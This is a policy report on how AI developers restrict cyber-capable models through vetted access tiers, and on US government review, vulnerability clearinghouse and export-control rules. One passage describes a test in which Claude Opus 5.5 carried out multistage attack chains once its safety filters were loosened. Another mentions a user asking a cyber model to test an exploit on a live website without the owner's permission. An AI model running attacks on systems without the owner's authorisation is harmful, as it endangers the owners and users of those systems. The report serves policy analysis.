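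Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight software and the networks that move money between banks. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, since most operators need only the defensive tier. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test such systems and list what the Red Team tier prevents them from doing. Anthropic and the US government review every applicant together. Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new review for the models they already used.

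Fable 5 also diverts biology requests, but this programme covers only security work, so it doesn't help a biologist with a legitimate question. Daybreak is also limited to security work.

### Two designs that moved closer together

The original contrast between credentialing individuals and choosing a group has faded. Anthropic now has a two-day target for applications to its lowest tier and accepts independent researchers, while OpenAI admits only organisations to Red and approves them separately for GPT-6 Cyber. Both companies seem to think that an identity check can support access to defensive tools, but that access to offensive tools should involve an employer or firm with something to lose.

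They differ more in what they unlock. Anthropic leaves the model alone and changes the safeguards around it. In a test described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the company ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten exercises that each required a whole chain of attack steps, with five attempts per exercise:

- Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt.
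- Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded.
- Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model succeeded in 34.

The 16 failures in the last group therefore came from the limits of the model's ability or from chance. Changing the filters was enough to take the model from doing none of this work to doing most of it, so Anthropic did not need a second model for these exercises. The test covers only multistage attacks, and the defensive tier helped about as little with these as Daybreak Blue did in OpenAI's test of advanced requests.

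OpenAI's approach takes longer because the company has to train and evaluate a separate model, which then becomes outdated. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its programming interface in February 2027 and has told customers to move to a newer model. But the extra training can make a model more skilled as well as more permissive. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, though it did worse on a test that included writing up the findings, partly because its reports were sometimes too short. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse.

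GPT-5.5-Cyber mostly gave trusted users access to abilities that the ordinary model already had. GPT-6 Cyber gives them abilities that no setting on the public model would provide, so a mistaken approval could do more harm.

OpenAI now uses both methods, since Red approval also reduces refusals on the unmodified Astra. Anthropic's method has the advantage of letting approved customers use a new general model as soon as the company adds it to the programme.

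### Work for clients

Both companies treat a firm's use of a model to protect itself separately from the firm's use of it on behalf of others, such as small hospitals and water utilities.

In June, OpenAI opened a partner programme that let security vendors build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into their products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). By August the partners included Accenture, IBM and Cisco, and they could apply for Blue or Red. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that access to the underlying model stays with the partner, who agrees the limits of each job with the customer and reviews the findings before anyone acts on them.

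Anthropic's rules are more precise about how firms with access to a model may use it to serve customers. In a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model, and customers receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed, such as a report or repaired code, never the model's raw output. In what Anthropic calls a constrained product, customers use a tool built on the model but can't give the model instructions or see its raw answers. Anthropic accepts these products only for defensive work and only when it can retain the data. It doesn't yet take applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. Each service or product needs its own approval, and a firm that serves customers without it can be removed from the programme.

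Under these rules, the security firm that tests a client hospital would need approval for a managed service as well as for an access tier. It could then send the hospital a report, and its own staff would decide whether to include a working exploit. The rules therefore rely heavily on the intermediary. TechInformed makes the same point about OpenAI's plan to reach small operators through security providers, noting that criminals already abuse the remote-management tools these firms use.

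### Retention and monitoring

Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider does not store their requests or the model's answers. This leaves the provider little to review for misuse afterwards.

Anthropic requires participants in the verification programme to let it retain data, except organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. The company is preparing a system that would let eligible customers store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that retention allows the company to detect bad actors, and that by default people must be able to review alerts from the automated monitoring. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service didn't support this review, so most Bedrock customers had to wait. The October rules did not specify how long the company keeps the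 data or how many people can read it.

OpenAI's position is looser. In April it warned that access to its permissive models might limit zero data retention, particularly for customers who reached the models through another company's platform. According to its help pages, OpenAI now handles access and zero retention separately. Daybreak approval doesn't include zero retention, and an organisation that already has it can use even GPT-6 Cyber after setting up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing. Customers can still opt out of having their Daybreak use train future models, according to The Vanguard USA. OpenAI lists monitoring among its controls for both tiers, but the Daybreak help pages don't describe what its staff may read or when.

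Glasswing members could keep using the models they already had under their existing terms, so the October rules may not govern how Anthropic handles their traffic on those models.

### Refusal and withdrawal

Anthropic has published more about why it might turn an organisation away. The October rules gave five kinds of reason. The organisation's main business may lie outside defence, Anthropic may be unable to confirm who the organisation is, or the organisation may not meet the requirements of the tier it applied for. Anthropic also considers whether someone could divert the capability or legally compel the organisation to hand over access, and it is more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

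Applicants can address doubts about their identity by providing better documents, but a company can do little about the laws of the country it operates in. Anthropic doesn't say how it weighs the five factors, so two similar firms could get different decisions without knowing why. Refused applicants may reapply after seven days, and an organisation that qualifies for a lower tier gets that access while Anthropic reviews its application for the higher one.

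OpenAI judges applicants on identity, risk, intended use and their ability to strengthen security more widely. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, but OpenAI's help pages don't list them. When an individual fails verification, OpenAI may offer another attempt. If the account remains ineligible, support staff can't overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it. The help pages don't describe a way to appeal to a separate reviewer.

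OpenAI and Anthropic can both reduce access without ending it. According to TechInformed, OpenAI's April action plan includes stricter blocking, smaller quotas, a new identity check and a move to a lower tier, and the company can also remove access when it detects abuse. Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

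Participants can also lose access for ordinary administrative reasons. Individual Daybreak users who let their paid plan lapse, or who no longer have a registered security key, may have to reapply, and approval is not guaranteed. If an organisation on Anthropic's programming platform exceeds the user limit for its tier, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

Mistakes are harder for users to correct. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, one user described losing access in July because of an ineligible payment plan and then getting stuck at the verification step. The user contacted Support, as the removal email instructed in case of errors, but Support replied that it could not override the result. Nobody has independently confirmed this account, but it is consistent with OpenAI's published rules. OpenAI has also acknowledged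 a technical problem in its verification process. After correcting it, the company removed Blue access from the affected individuals, apologised, and asked them to reapply under the current requirements, without promising to restore their access.

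## The US government's part in choosing who gets access

US officials already take part in some of the developers' decisions about access. They helped to choose the first customers for GPT-5.6 Sol, and they review every applicant for Anthropic's Specialized Access tier together with the company. Both are examples of a government-industry partnership, which here means an arrangement in which officials and AI developers do at least one of four things together. Each gives the state a different kind of influence:

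- Testing models gives officials knowledge. They learn what a model can do before the public does, but the developer still decides whether to release it.
- Sharing information about software flaws gives them a say in which flaws get attention first, and early knowledge of flaws that nobody has fixed.
- Choosing early users gives them power over particular companies, since an organisation left off the list has to wait while its competitors use the model.
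- Buying models gives them a customer's leverage, because they can reward a developer with contracts or shut it out of them.

Of the government's functions, only choosing early users directly determines who gets access, but the others can affect it. If a test result worries officials, they may ask for a limited launch, and a developer that hopes for federal contracts has a reason to agree.

### Executive Order 14409

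President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Executive orders direct federal agencies and do not by themselves bind private companies. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had been ready to sign a nearly identical draft in late May but abruptly postponed the signing. An earlier, unsigned draft would have made the review of new models mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

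BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes between the May draft and the signed order. The draft gave the government access to a model up to 90 days before other partners. The signed order reduced this to a maximum of 30 days, though some industry officials had pushed for 14. It also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the lead agencies must consult. The Commerce Department includes both CAISI, which tests models, and BIS, which can restrict their export.

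Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the process for new models, which starts with a test. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold a model must pass to count as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director (the president's main adviser on cybersecurity) and other officials.

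Keeping the test classified makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to score just below the threshold. The developer may also be unable to predict whether its model will qualify, although the order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate. The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous mainly because of its biology capabilities would fall outside the order's definition.

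A developer can ask for a determination while the model is still in development. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Under the order's text, this period ends when the first outside partners get the model, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before everyone else. A developer could follow the framework by giving the government the full 30 days and then running a six-week preview for partners, which would make the public wait about ten weeks.

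Under the order, developers can then work with the government to select organisations for early access, with the aim of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. The order sets no criteria for the selection and no rule for resolving disagreements between the developer and the government. Tom's Hardware quotes Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who worries that officials could use such powers against companies in conflict with the administration.

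The government can also use its influence to widen access. A separate part of the order directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These organisations are the least likely to get into a developer's programme on their own.

The last part of section 3 rules out reading the section as authority to require a licence, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models. This gives developers only limited protection, because a later clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, including export controls. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. A company that officials kept off a partner list could not sue on the basis of the order, although it might have a claim under another law.

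### Government testing

Government testers had access to unreleased models before the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave major new models to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI, before and after public release. The agreements left out some leading developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

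The UK's AISI, which has also had access to restricted models from OpenAI and Anthropic, has no power to stop an American company from releasing a model. Its influence comes mostly from publishing its findings, as it did with Mythos Preview, because customers, rival developers and other governments can act on them.

Outsiders can't examine the NSA's benchmark, but its result determines whether a model enters the framework. An intelligence agency is therefore responsible for the most consequential federal test. The order gives NIST only a consulting role and does not mention CAISI.

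The NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, so it has its own uses for a model that finds unknown flaws. A developer would want to know whether the agency may use the model in its operations during the 30 days, or only test it. The order requires terms on use, confidentiality and intellectual property, but leaves the agencies and developers to set them. The Congressional Research Service adds that officials may ask developers probing questions about a model's architecture and training data, and that federal systems holding the answers could attract attackers.

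It also points out that dangerous models could escape the review if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem. A review before launch also can't cover later changes to a model, such as the improvement AISI measured between two versions of Mythos Preview.

### The clearinghouse and Gold Eagle

Once AI models can find many flaws, software maintainers may receive more reports than they can investigate, and several organisations may report the same flaw. Section 2 of the order therefore told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, a central service that would coordinate the search for flaws, check the findings and help distribute fixes. The administration announced it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury manages it, with contributions from CISA, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and industry,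 according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026).

Gold Eagle receives reports of flaws that AI tools have found, checks that the flaws are real, removes duplicates and ranks the remaining reports. This sorting is new. Gold Eagle then sends selected reports to VINCE, an existing platform where researchers, software vendors and coordinators work out a fix before the flaw becomes public. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center has run VINCE since 2020 and has coordinated such disclosures since 1988. Some early reports mistakenly described the platform as new.

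The government also plans to look for flaws itself. A senior White House official told reporters that it would use closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for some of the searching. Gold Eagle can therefore spread the benefits of a restricted model without giving more people access to it. For example, a small water company could fix a flaw that Mythos had found without applying to Anthropic for access. WaterISAC, an information-sharing group for water utilities, tells its members in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) that it takes part in Gold Eagle and will pass on relevant findings. Members can also apply to join Gold Eagle directly.

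How much this helps depends on whether anyone installs the fixes. Gold Eagle coordinates the work but does not order companies to repair anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Its influence comes from the ranking. A vendor with 50 reports and time for five will probably start with the ones the government has marked urgent, and users of its other products will wait.

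Companies also have reasons to hesitate before sending reports. At the launch, the administration had not published rules on confidentiality, how it would set priorities or how companies could take part, according to National Law Review. A company might also worry that regulators would use its report against it, a natural concern for a bank because the Treasury also houses the regulator of national banks.

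A 2015 law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, protects companies from some liability when they share information about threats. The law firm Wiley Rein warned in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that the law would expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it, and advised participants to consider whether contracts could provide similar protection. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the 2027 fiscal year.

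### The government as a customer

Three days after signing the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. This makes the agencies a large potential customer for developers, and officials could withhold that business.

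The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk shortly before the company launched Mythos Preview. The designation barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* links the designation to Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Anthropic sued to overturn it, and the case was still unresolved when Trump signed the order.

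CPO Magazine refers to reports that the NSA and CISA were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in government code and networks while Anthropic remained on the blacklist. If those reports are right, the government and the developer have leverage over each other. Officials can hurt a developer by refusing to buy its models, but this also hurts the government when its own agencies want one of them.

Federal purchasing can also affect whether a company joins the review of new models. TechTarget questions whether the review will be voluntary in practice for vendors that work with federal agencies or are bidding for contracts. A developer could legally decline and still fear losing a sale.

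### The GPT-5.6 preview

Officials helped choose who could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before the framework was ready. OpenAI had spent about a month showing the model to the government, including at early June meetings between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company expected it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve individual customers.

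The request came out of talks with the National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science and technology policy office. The order gives neither office the lead on new models. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that Altman told employees on 24 June that the government wanted a limited launch, and that his memo described approval "on a customer by customer basis". OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to proceed until more agencies had agreed.

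OpenAI announced the preview on 26 June. It covered the most capable model, Sol, as well as the mid-tier Terra and the cheaper Luna. About 20 organisations got access, some of them through Amazon's cloud platform Bedrock (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI did not name the organisations.

OpenAI's public account was milder than Altman's memo. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote that it was starting with a small group at the government's request and had told the government which partners were taking part. Sharing a list leaves the choice to OpenAI, whereas requiring approval for each name lets officials reject a customer. The memo is more direct evidence of what OpenAI's management believed at the time, but it is known through press reports and doesn't show whether officials rejected anyone.

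In the same announcement, OpenAI said it did not want this kind of government access process to become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and international partners. The company said it had agreed because a short preview was the best way to reach a broad release. It also wanted to work with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later models, according to CNA's *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

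Each week of delay leaves most defenders without the new model, which is a reasonable objection, but it also denies the model to attackers who would have used the public version. Whether the delay helps depends on who is on the list and what they do with the time. Many people benefit if the 20 partners maintain widely used software and fix flaws in it, but few others gain anything from the wait if the partners are mostly large companies testing a new product.

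OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly in July, so the restriction lasted weeks, as the company had predicted. Officials have since kept a role in a narrower group of cases, the joint reviews for Anthropic's Specialized Access tier. The GPT-5.6 restriction had temporarily kept everyone outside the preview from using a general-purpose model.

### Whether participation is voluntary

In July, CNBC reported that the White House was dictating access to new models, and officials denied it. Altman's memo supports CNBC's account in the case of the GPT-5.6 preview, if the government did approve each customer. Officials also had some basis for their denial, because OpenAI agreed to the preview and no public order required it, so the disagreement is partly about what "voluntary" means.

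The argument that such a request isn't voluntary has three premises:

1. A company does not freely agree to a request if it has good reason to expect severe punishment for refusing.
2. The US government can impose such a punishment on an AI developer, because it can use export controls against a model.
3. In June 2026, OpenAI had good reason to expect that a refusal might lead to this.

If all three are true, OpenAI's consent was not voluntary, whatever the executive order called it.

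It is fairly uncontroversial that agreeing under a clear threat is not consent. People do not call a payment a gift if the recipient has threatened to burn down the payer's shop. But the government always has some power over the companies it deals with. If that power alone ruled out consent, no company could ever cooperate with a government voluntarily. The argument therefore needs a reason to connect the request with the punishment.

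Earlier in June, the Commerce Department's directive had led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, which showed that the government could act. A company that sells access to its newest models would lose far more money if they went offline for an unknown period than if it limited their release for a few weeks.

OpenAI's expectations are harder to establish. The timing and the call from Lutnick, whose department had issued the directive, both support the argument. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Fear of the directive can't explain cooperation that began before it, although it may explain why OpenAI accepted stricter terms than it had expected.

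The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that Anthropic had worked with the government to look for security problems in Fable and that officials raised no objection when it announced the release. If so, the directive wasn't a punishment for refusing to cooperate, which weakens the claim that refusal leads to export controls. But it also suggests that cooperating with some officials doesn't protect a company from others. A cautious developer would then want approval from every agency that could intervene, which is close to what Lutnick advised.

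Against this argument, Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that the framework gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. A developer that declines to join breaks no rule in the order. OpenAI also described its situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI criticised the process in public on the day it complied, and it got its broad release soon after. A company under serious threat might have been more careful about what it said.

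This reply rebuts the claim that the order created a licence, but it does less to show that OpenAI could comfortably have refused. A company waiting to release a major product has a reason to call its cooperation voluntary, because this reassures customers and avoids a quarrel with officials. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice even without export controls, because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and reputational damage.

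The GPT-5.6 preview is therefore best described as legally voluntary but difficult to refuse, though the evidence does not show that anyone threatened OpenAI. There would be stronger evidence that such requests are voluntary if a developer declined one, released its model on schedule and suffered no retaliation. Congress could also settle the question by making some tests compulsory and defining what officials may do with the results. The Congressional Research Service lists this as an option and suggests that lawmakers consider how the action against Anthropic affects other companies' willingness to comply.

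### The August framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework around the 1 August deadline. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that it was final and that industry partners would meet the next day to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details of its content.

The order roughly outlined the framework, which had to include a way for developers to find out whether a model is covered, terms for the government's early access, and a procedure for choosing trusted partners. A few days before the deadline, Hess (2026) listed the main open questions in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*: the exact review process, what counts as a frontier model, and whether taking part would really be voluntary. The administration completed the framework but did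 not publish the text, so the public still did not have answers to these questions.

The framework reportedly exempts some open models. This would make the review easier to run, since many small groups publish models, most of them far less capable than GPT-5.6 or Mythos. It would also spare developers a delay when a comparable model is already available to download. But if the exemption covered a model with new and dangerous cyber skills, it would remove the review where it matters most, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. It would therefore be much safer to base the exemption on what a model can do than only on how its developer releases it.

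The White House had still not released the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Later that month, the administration and six technology companies signed a separate accord on the companies' internal controls and audits, and in December they set dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord covers how developers monitor their own models and does not include a procedure for choosing early users.

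## How export controls work

Executive Order 14409 gave officials no new power to license AI models and left the Commerce Department's power over exports unchanged. That power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the government to restrict exports of goods, software and technology for national security and foreign policy reasons. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

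Most exports need no licence, and exporters must work out for themselves which ones do. BIS's *Part 732*, the official guide, lists five facts that determine the answer: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do, such as financing a missile programme. The AI developers' access tiers depend mostly on the recipient and the purpose. Export licensing also depends on these, but the assessment usually begins with the item and the country.

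### One sale, step by step

Suppose a US supplier wants to sell 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips, built into servers, to a Malaysian company that runs a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. The company plans to rent 1,000 of the chips to a firm headquartered in China and the rest to local businesses.

The supplier first checks whether the EAR apply. According to BIS's *Part 734*, the EAR cover almost everything in the United States and US-made items anywhere, except items that another agency controls exclusively, such as weapons under the State Department's rules. They also cover some foreign goods made with US technology, and foreign goods whose controlled US content exceeds a set share, usually 25%, or 10% for goods going to an embargoed country. The servers are covered, even after they arrive. If the Malaysian company later shipped them to China, that would be a re-export (a shipment of a covered item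 from one foreign country to another) and could need its own licence.

Published software and information are generally outside the EAR. A developer can therefore post model weights publicly without a licence, but may need one to send unpublished weights to a single laboratory abroad. This exclusion protects the free exchange of information, but it also leaves public release, which nobody can reverse, outside the rules. Some files for producing firearms, however, remain covered even after publication.

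Next, the supplier looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, which describes controlled items and gives the reason for each control. High-end AI chips come under entry 3A090 and servers containing them under 4A090. Exporters can classify an item themselves or ask BIS to do it, but an exporter who misclassifies an item by mistake still needs any licence it requires. An item that is covered but not listed is labelled EAR99 and can usually be exported to most countries without a licence.

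Whether a list-based control applies depends on the item's list entry and the destination. For many items, the exporter looks up the destination on a table called the Country Chart, where an X means that a licence is required. AI chips have their own list, which covered about 40 countries until November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips on to China. The sale therefore needs a licence. If the data centre's owner had its headquarters in the United States, the sale would be exempt, subject to monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

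The supplier must also check everyone involved in the sale. End-user controls restrict dealings with particular people and organisations, including those that BIS has banned from receiving US exports. They can apply even to EAR99 items. The Malaysian company passes this check, but the supplier still has to consider how the company will use the chips.

End-use controls require a licence for certain purposes, such as making missiles. The November rule added an end-use control for data centres anywhere in the world. It applies when the supplier knows that a data centre will give a company headquartered in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the EAR's measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that this threshold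 equals about 750 H100 chips.

The Chinese tenant's 1,000 chips are over the limit, so the sale triggers the end-use control. If the tenant rented only 500, the sale would not trigger it, but renting another 300 at a linked data centre would bring the total to 800 and trigger it. The same control would apply to a data centre in France, even though France is not on the list of countries for which the chips themselves need a licence.

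The rule depends on what the supplier knows, so a supplier might prefer not to ask questions. BIS normally lets exporters rely on a customer's statements unless they notice a red flag, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business, but it forbids them from deliberately avoiding information. It expects more from those who supply data centres. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), these suppliers should keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, that is a red flag the supplier must resolve before going ahead.

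The last possibility is a licence exception, a standing permission for exports that meet published conditions. Exceptions generally don't override end-use controls, so the supplier would need to apply for a licence. BIS would review the application case by case and could attach conditions to the licence.

The data centre's obligations continue after the chips arrive. Even if it had only local tenants at the time of the sale, it would need permission from BIS to rent 1,000 chips to the Chinese firm later. This differs markedly from earlier BIS advice, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale thinks BIS appears to claim more authority in the rule than it had used before.

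### Deemed exports and "is informed" letters

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* counts releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export, called a deemed export, even if nothing leaves the country. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. Deemed exports do not include releases of object code, the version that a computer runs.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a chip company in California shows controlled designs to an engineer who was born in China but is now a Canadian citizen, it has exported them to Canada. If the engineer becomes a permanent resident of the United States, she no longer counts as a foreign person, so the company can show her the designs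 without a licence.

Most of these rules are public and apply to every exporter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for specified transactions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that BIS can send these letters confidentially. BIS's power to send them comes from the end-use and end-user rules, several of which allow it to tell a company that certain exports carry an unacceptable risk, even if the item is not on the control list.

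The letter's main advantage is speed. In August 2022, BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to send its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. BIS published general rules for such chips that October. A letter can therefore restrict a dangerous product while officials write a rule. Until they do, however, a competitor may be free to export a similar product and may not know why the first company has stopped.

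The June 2026 directive to Anthropic was also an "is informed" letter. It relied partly on a section about foreign military intelligence, and lawyers dispute whether this was a proper use of the power.

### Encryption

The US government has tried before to control software that is useful to nearly everyone. One example is encryption, which scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks and ordinary companies needed it in the 1990s, but it also made spying harder for the NSA. Until 1996, the State Department treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes.

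Software companies could easily export only weakened products, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible values. In 1995, a French student found a key used by the export version of Netscape's browser by trying possible values on about 120 computers for eight days. The version Netscape sold in the United States used 128-bit keys, which would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as much work to find.

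The controls were also hard to enforce on code that people could copy. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. His supporters later printed the source code as a book, exported it legally and scanned it back into a computer in Europe. Under Part 734 of the EAR, a printed book of encryption source code is still outside the regulations, but the electronic version can be subject to them.

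President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list in late 1996. At first, companies could export somewhat stronger products if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In 1998 the government began to allow exports of strong encryption to certain types of customer, including insurers, medical organisations and foreign subsidiaries of US companies. Banks had received similar treatment earlier. By January 2000 companies could sell retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review.

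Foreign competition was one reason for the change, since buyers who couldn't get strong encryption from American companies could get it elsewhere. Another was a series of lawsuits arguing that source code is speech. The weak encryption did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force many modern websites and browsers to use export-grade encryption that was still in their software, and then break it.

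What remains is a broad permission called License Exception ENC. It sorts encryption products into three main classes:

- Exporters can classify most ordinary products themselves and ship them immediately, sometimes with an annual report.
- For certain components, developer toolkits and unusual forms of encryption, they must send BIS a classification request, and can generally ship 30 days later.
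- The most sensitive class includes high-capacity network equipment, unpublished source code and tools for breaking into networks. It also requires a request and a wait, and sales to some foreign government customers still need a licence.

The rules also depend on who receives the export. A US company can send encryption to its own foreign subsidiaries without first asking BIS to classify it. A similar exemption covers exports to private companies headquartered in about 30 friendly countries when they use the encryption to develop products. Neither exemption applies to embargoed countries.

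In OpenAI's grid of models and approval levels, access also depends on both the product and the customer. But the encryption exception mostly relies on published categories that exporters can apply without asking anyone, whereas a developer has to approve each applicant to its upper tiers. The published rules are faster and more predictable, but they can't account for a particular customer's record or plans unless BIS has written a condition about them.

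PGP is a close precedent for open weights, but its spread abroad says less about whether the government could restrict a hosted model.

### Intrusion software

The United States coordinates much of its control list through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use items. The group includes Russia but not China. Members decide by consensus, and each has to put the lists into its own law.

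In 2013 the members added controls connected with intrusion software. Such software is designed to avoid a device's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and then to take or change data or make the device run outside instructions. Several governments were worried about companies that sold spyware to repressive regimes. The controls apply to products specially designed to create, control or deliver intrusion software, and to technology for developing it, but not to the intrusion software itself.

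Security researchers worried most about the control on technology, because a researcher's explanation of a flaw to a software company can also help someone write an exploit. In 2015 BIS proposed a US version of the controls and received hundreds of comments, many of which warned that researchers would need licences to report flaws to foreign companies. BIS did not adopt the proposal, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate the controls.

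In 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to a cyber incident. Vulnerability disclosure covers finding a flaw, reporting it to the people who fix it or coordinate the fix, and analysing it with them. The exemption protects exchanges such as CERT Polska's reports to MikroTik. Selling the same information to a broker who supplies hackers would not qualify.

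BIS adopted its version of the controls in 2021, and they took effect in March 2022. They came with another licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which permits most sales to most countries but has stricter rules for government customers in countries of concern. Exporters can't use it if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the product on a system without the system owner's permission. Information about the owner's permission was also missing when a user asked GPT-5.5-Cyber to test an exploit on a live website.

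A general-purpose model probably doesn't fall under the intrusion software controls merely because it can write exploits, since it was not specially designed to do so. A model trained specifically for offensive work would be a harder case.

### Validated End Users

The Validated End User (VEU) programme is export control's closest equivalent to a vetted-user tier. BIS approves a recipient in advance, and exporters can then send it agreed items without applying for a licence each time. The programme began in 2007 with companies in China, and BIS later opened it to India.

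The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves companies under rules that contain most of the parts of an access tier. Applicants list the items they want, and officials consider each applicant's record, relationships with other companies, and ability to prevent misuse. An approved company may use the items only at facilities it owns or effectively controls, and must accept inspections by US officials. It must also promptly report any important change in the information it supplied. BIS can suspend or revoke the approval.

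A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides which companies to approve or remove. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748—End-User Review Committee Procedures* requires a unanimous vote to approve a company but only a majority to remove one. Any one department can therefore block an applicant, but it cannot stop the others from removing an approved company.

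Approval can make a company dependent on the programme. In 2025 BIS revoked the approvals of several chip plants in China, including ones owned by Samsung and SK Hynix, in its rule *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*. The plants kept their existing equipment, but their suppliers would need licences for new shipments. Revoking a VEU approval mainly affects future deliveries, whereas an AI developer can end hosted access at once.

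BIS extended the programme to data centres in October 2024. Three months later, it split the new approval into two types. Companies from the closest US partners could seek a universal approval for data centres in most of the world. Other eligible companies could seek a national approval for one country at a time. National approval came with a limit on computing power that would rise to about 5 billion units by 2027, equivalent to more than 300,000 H100 chips. Companies with national approval had to give BIS a list of their current customers twice a year.

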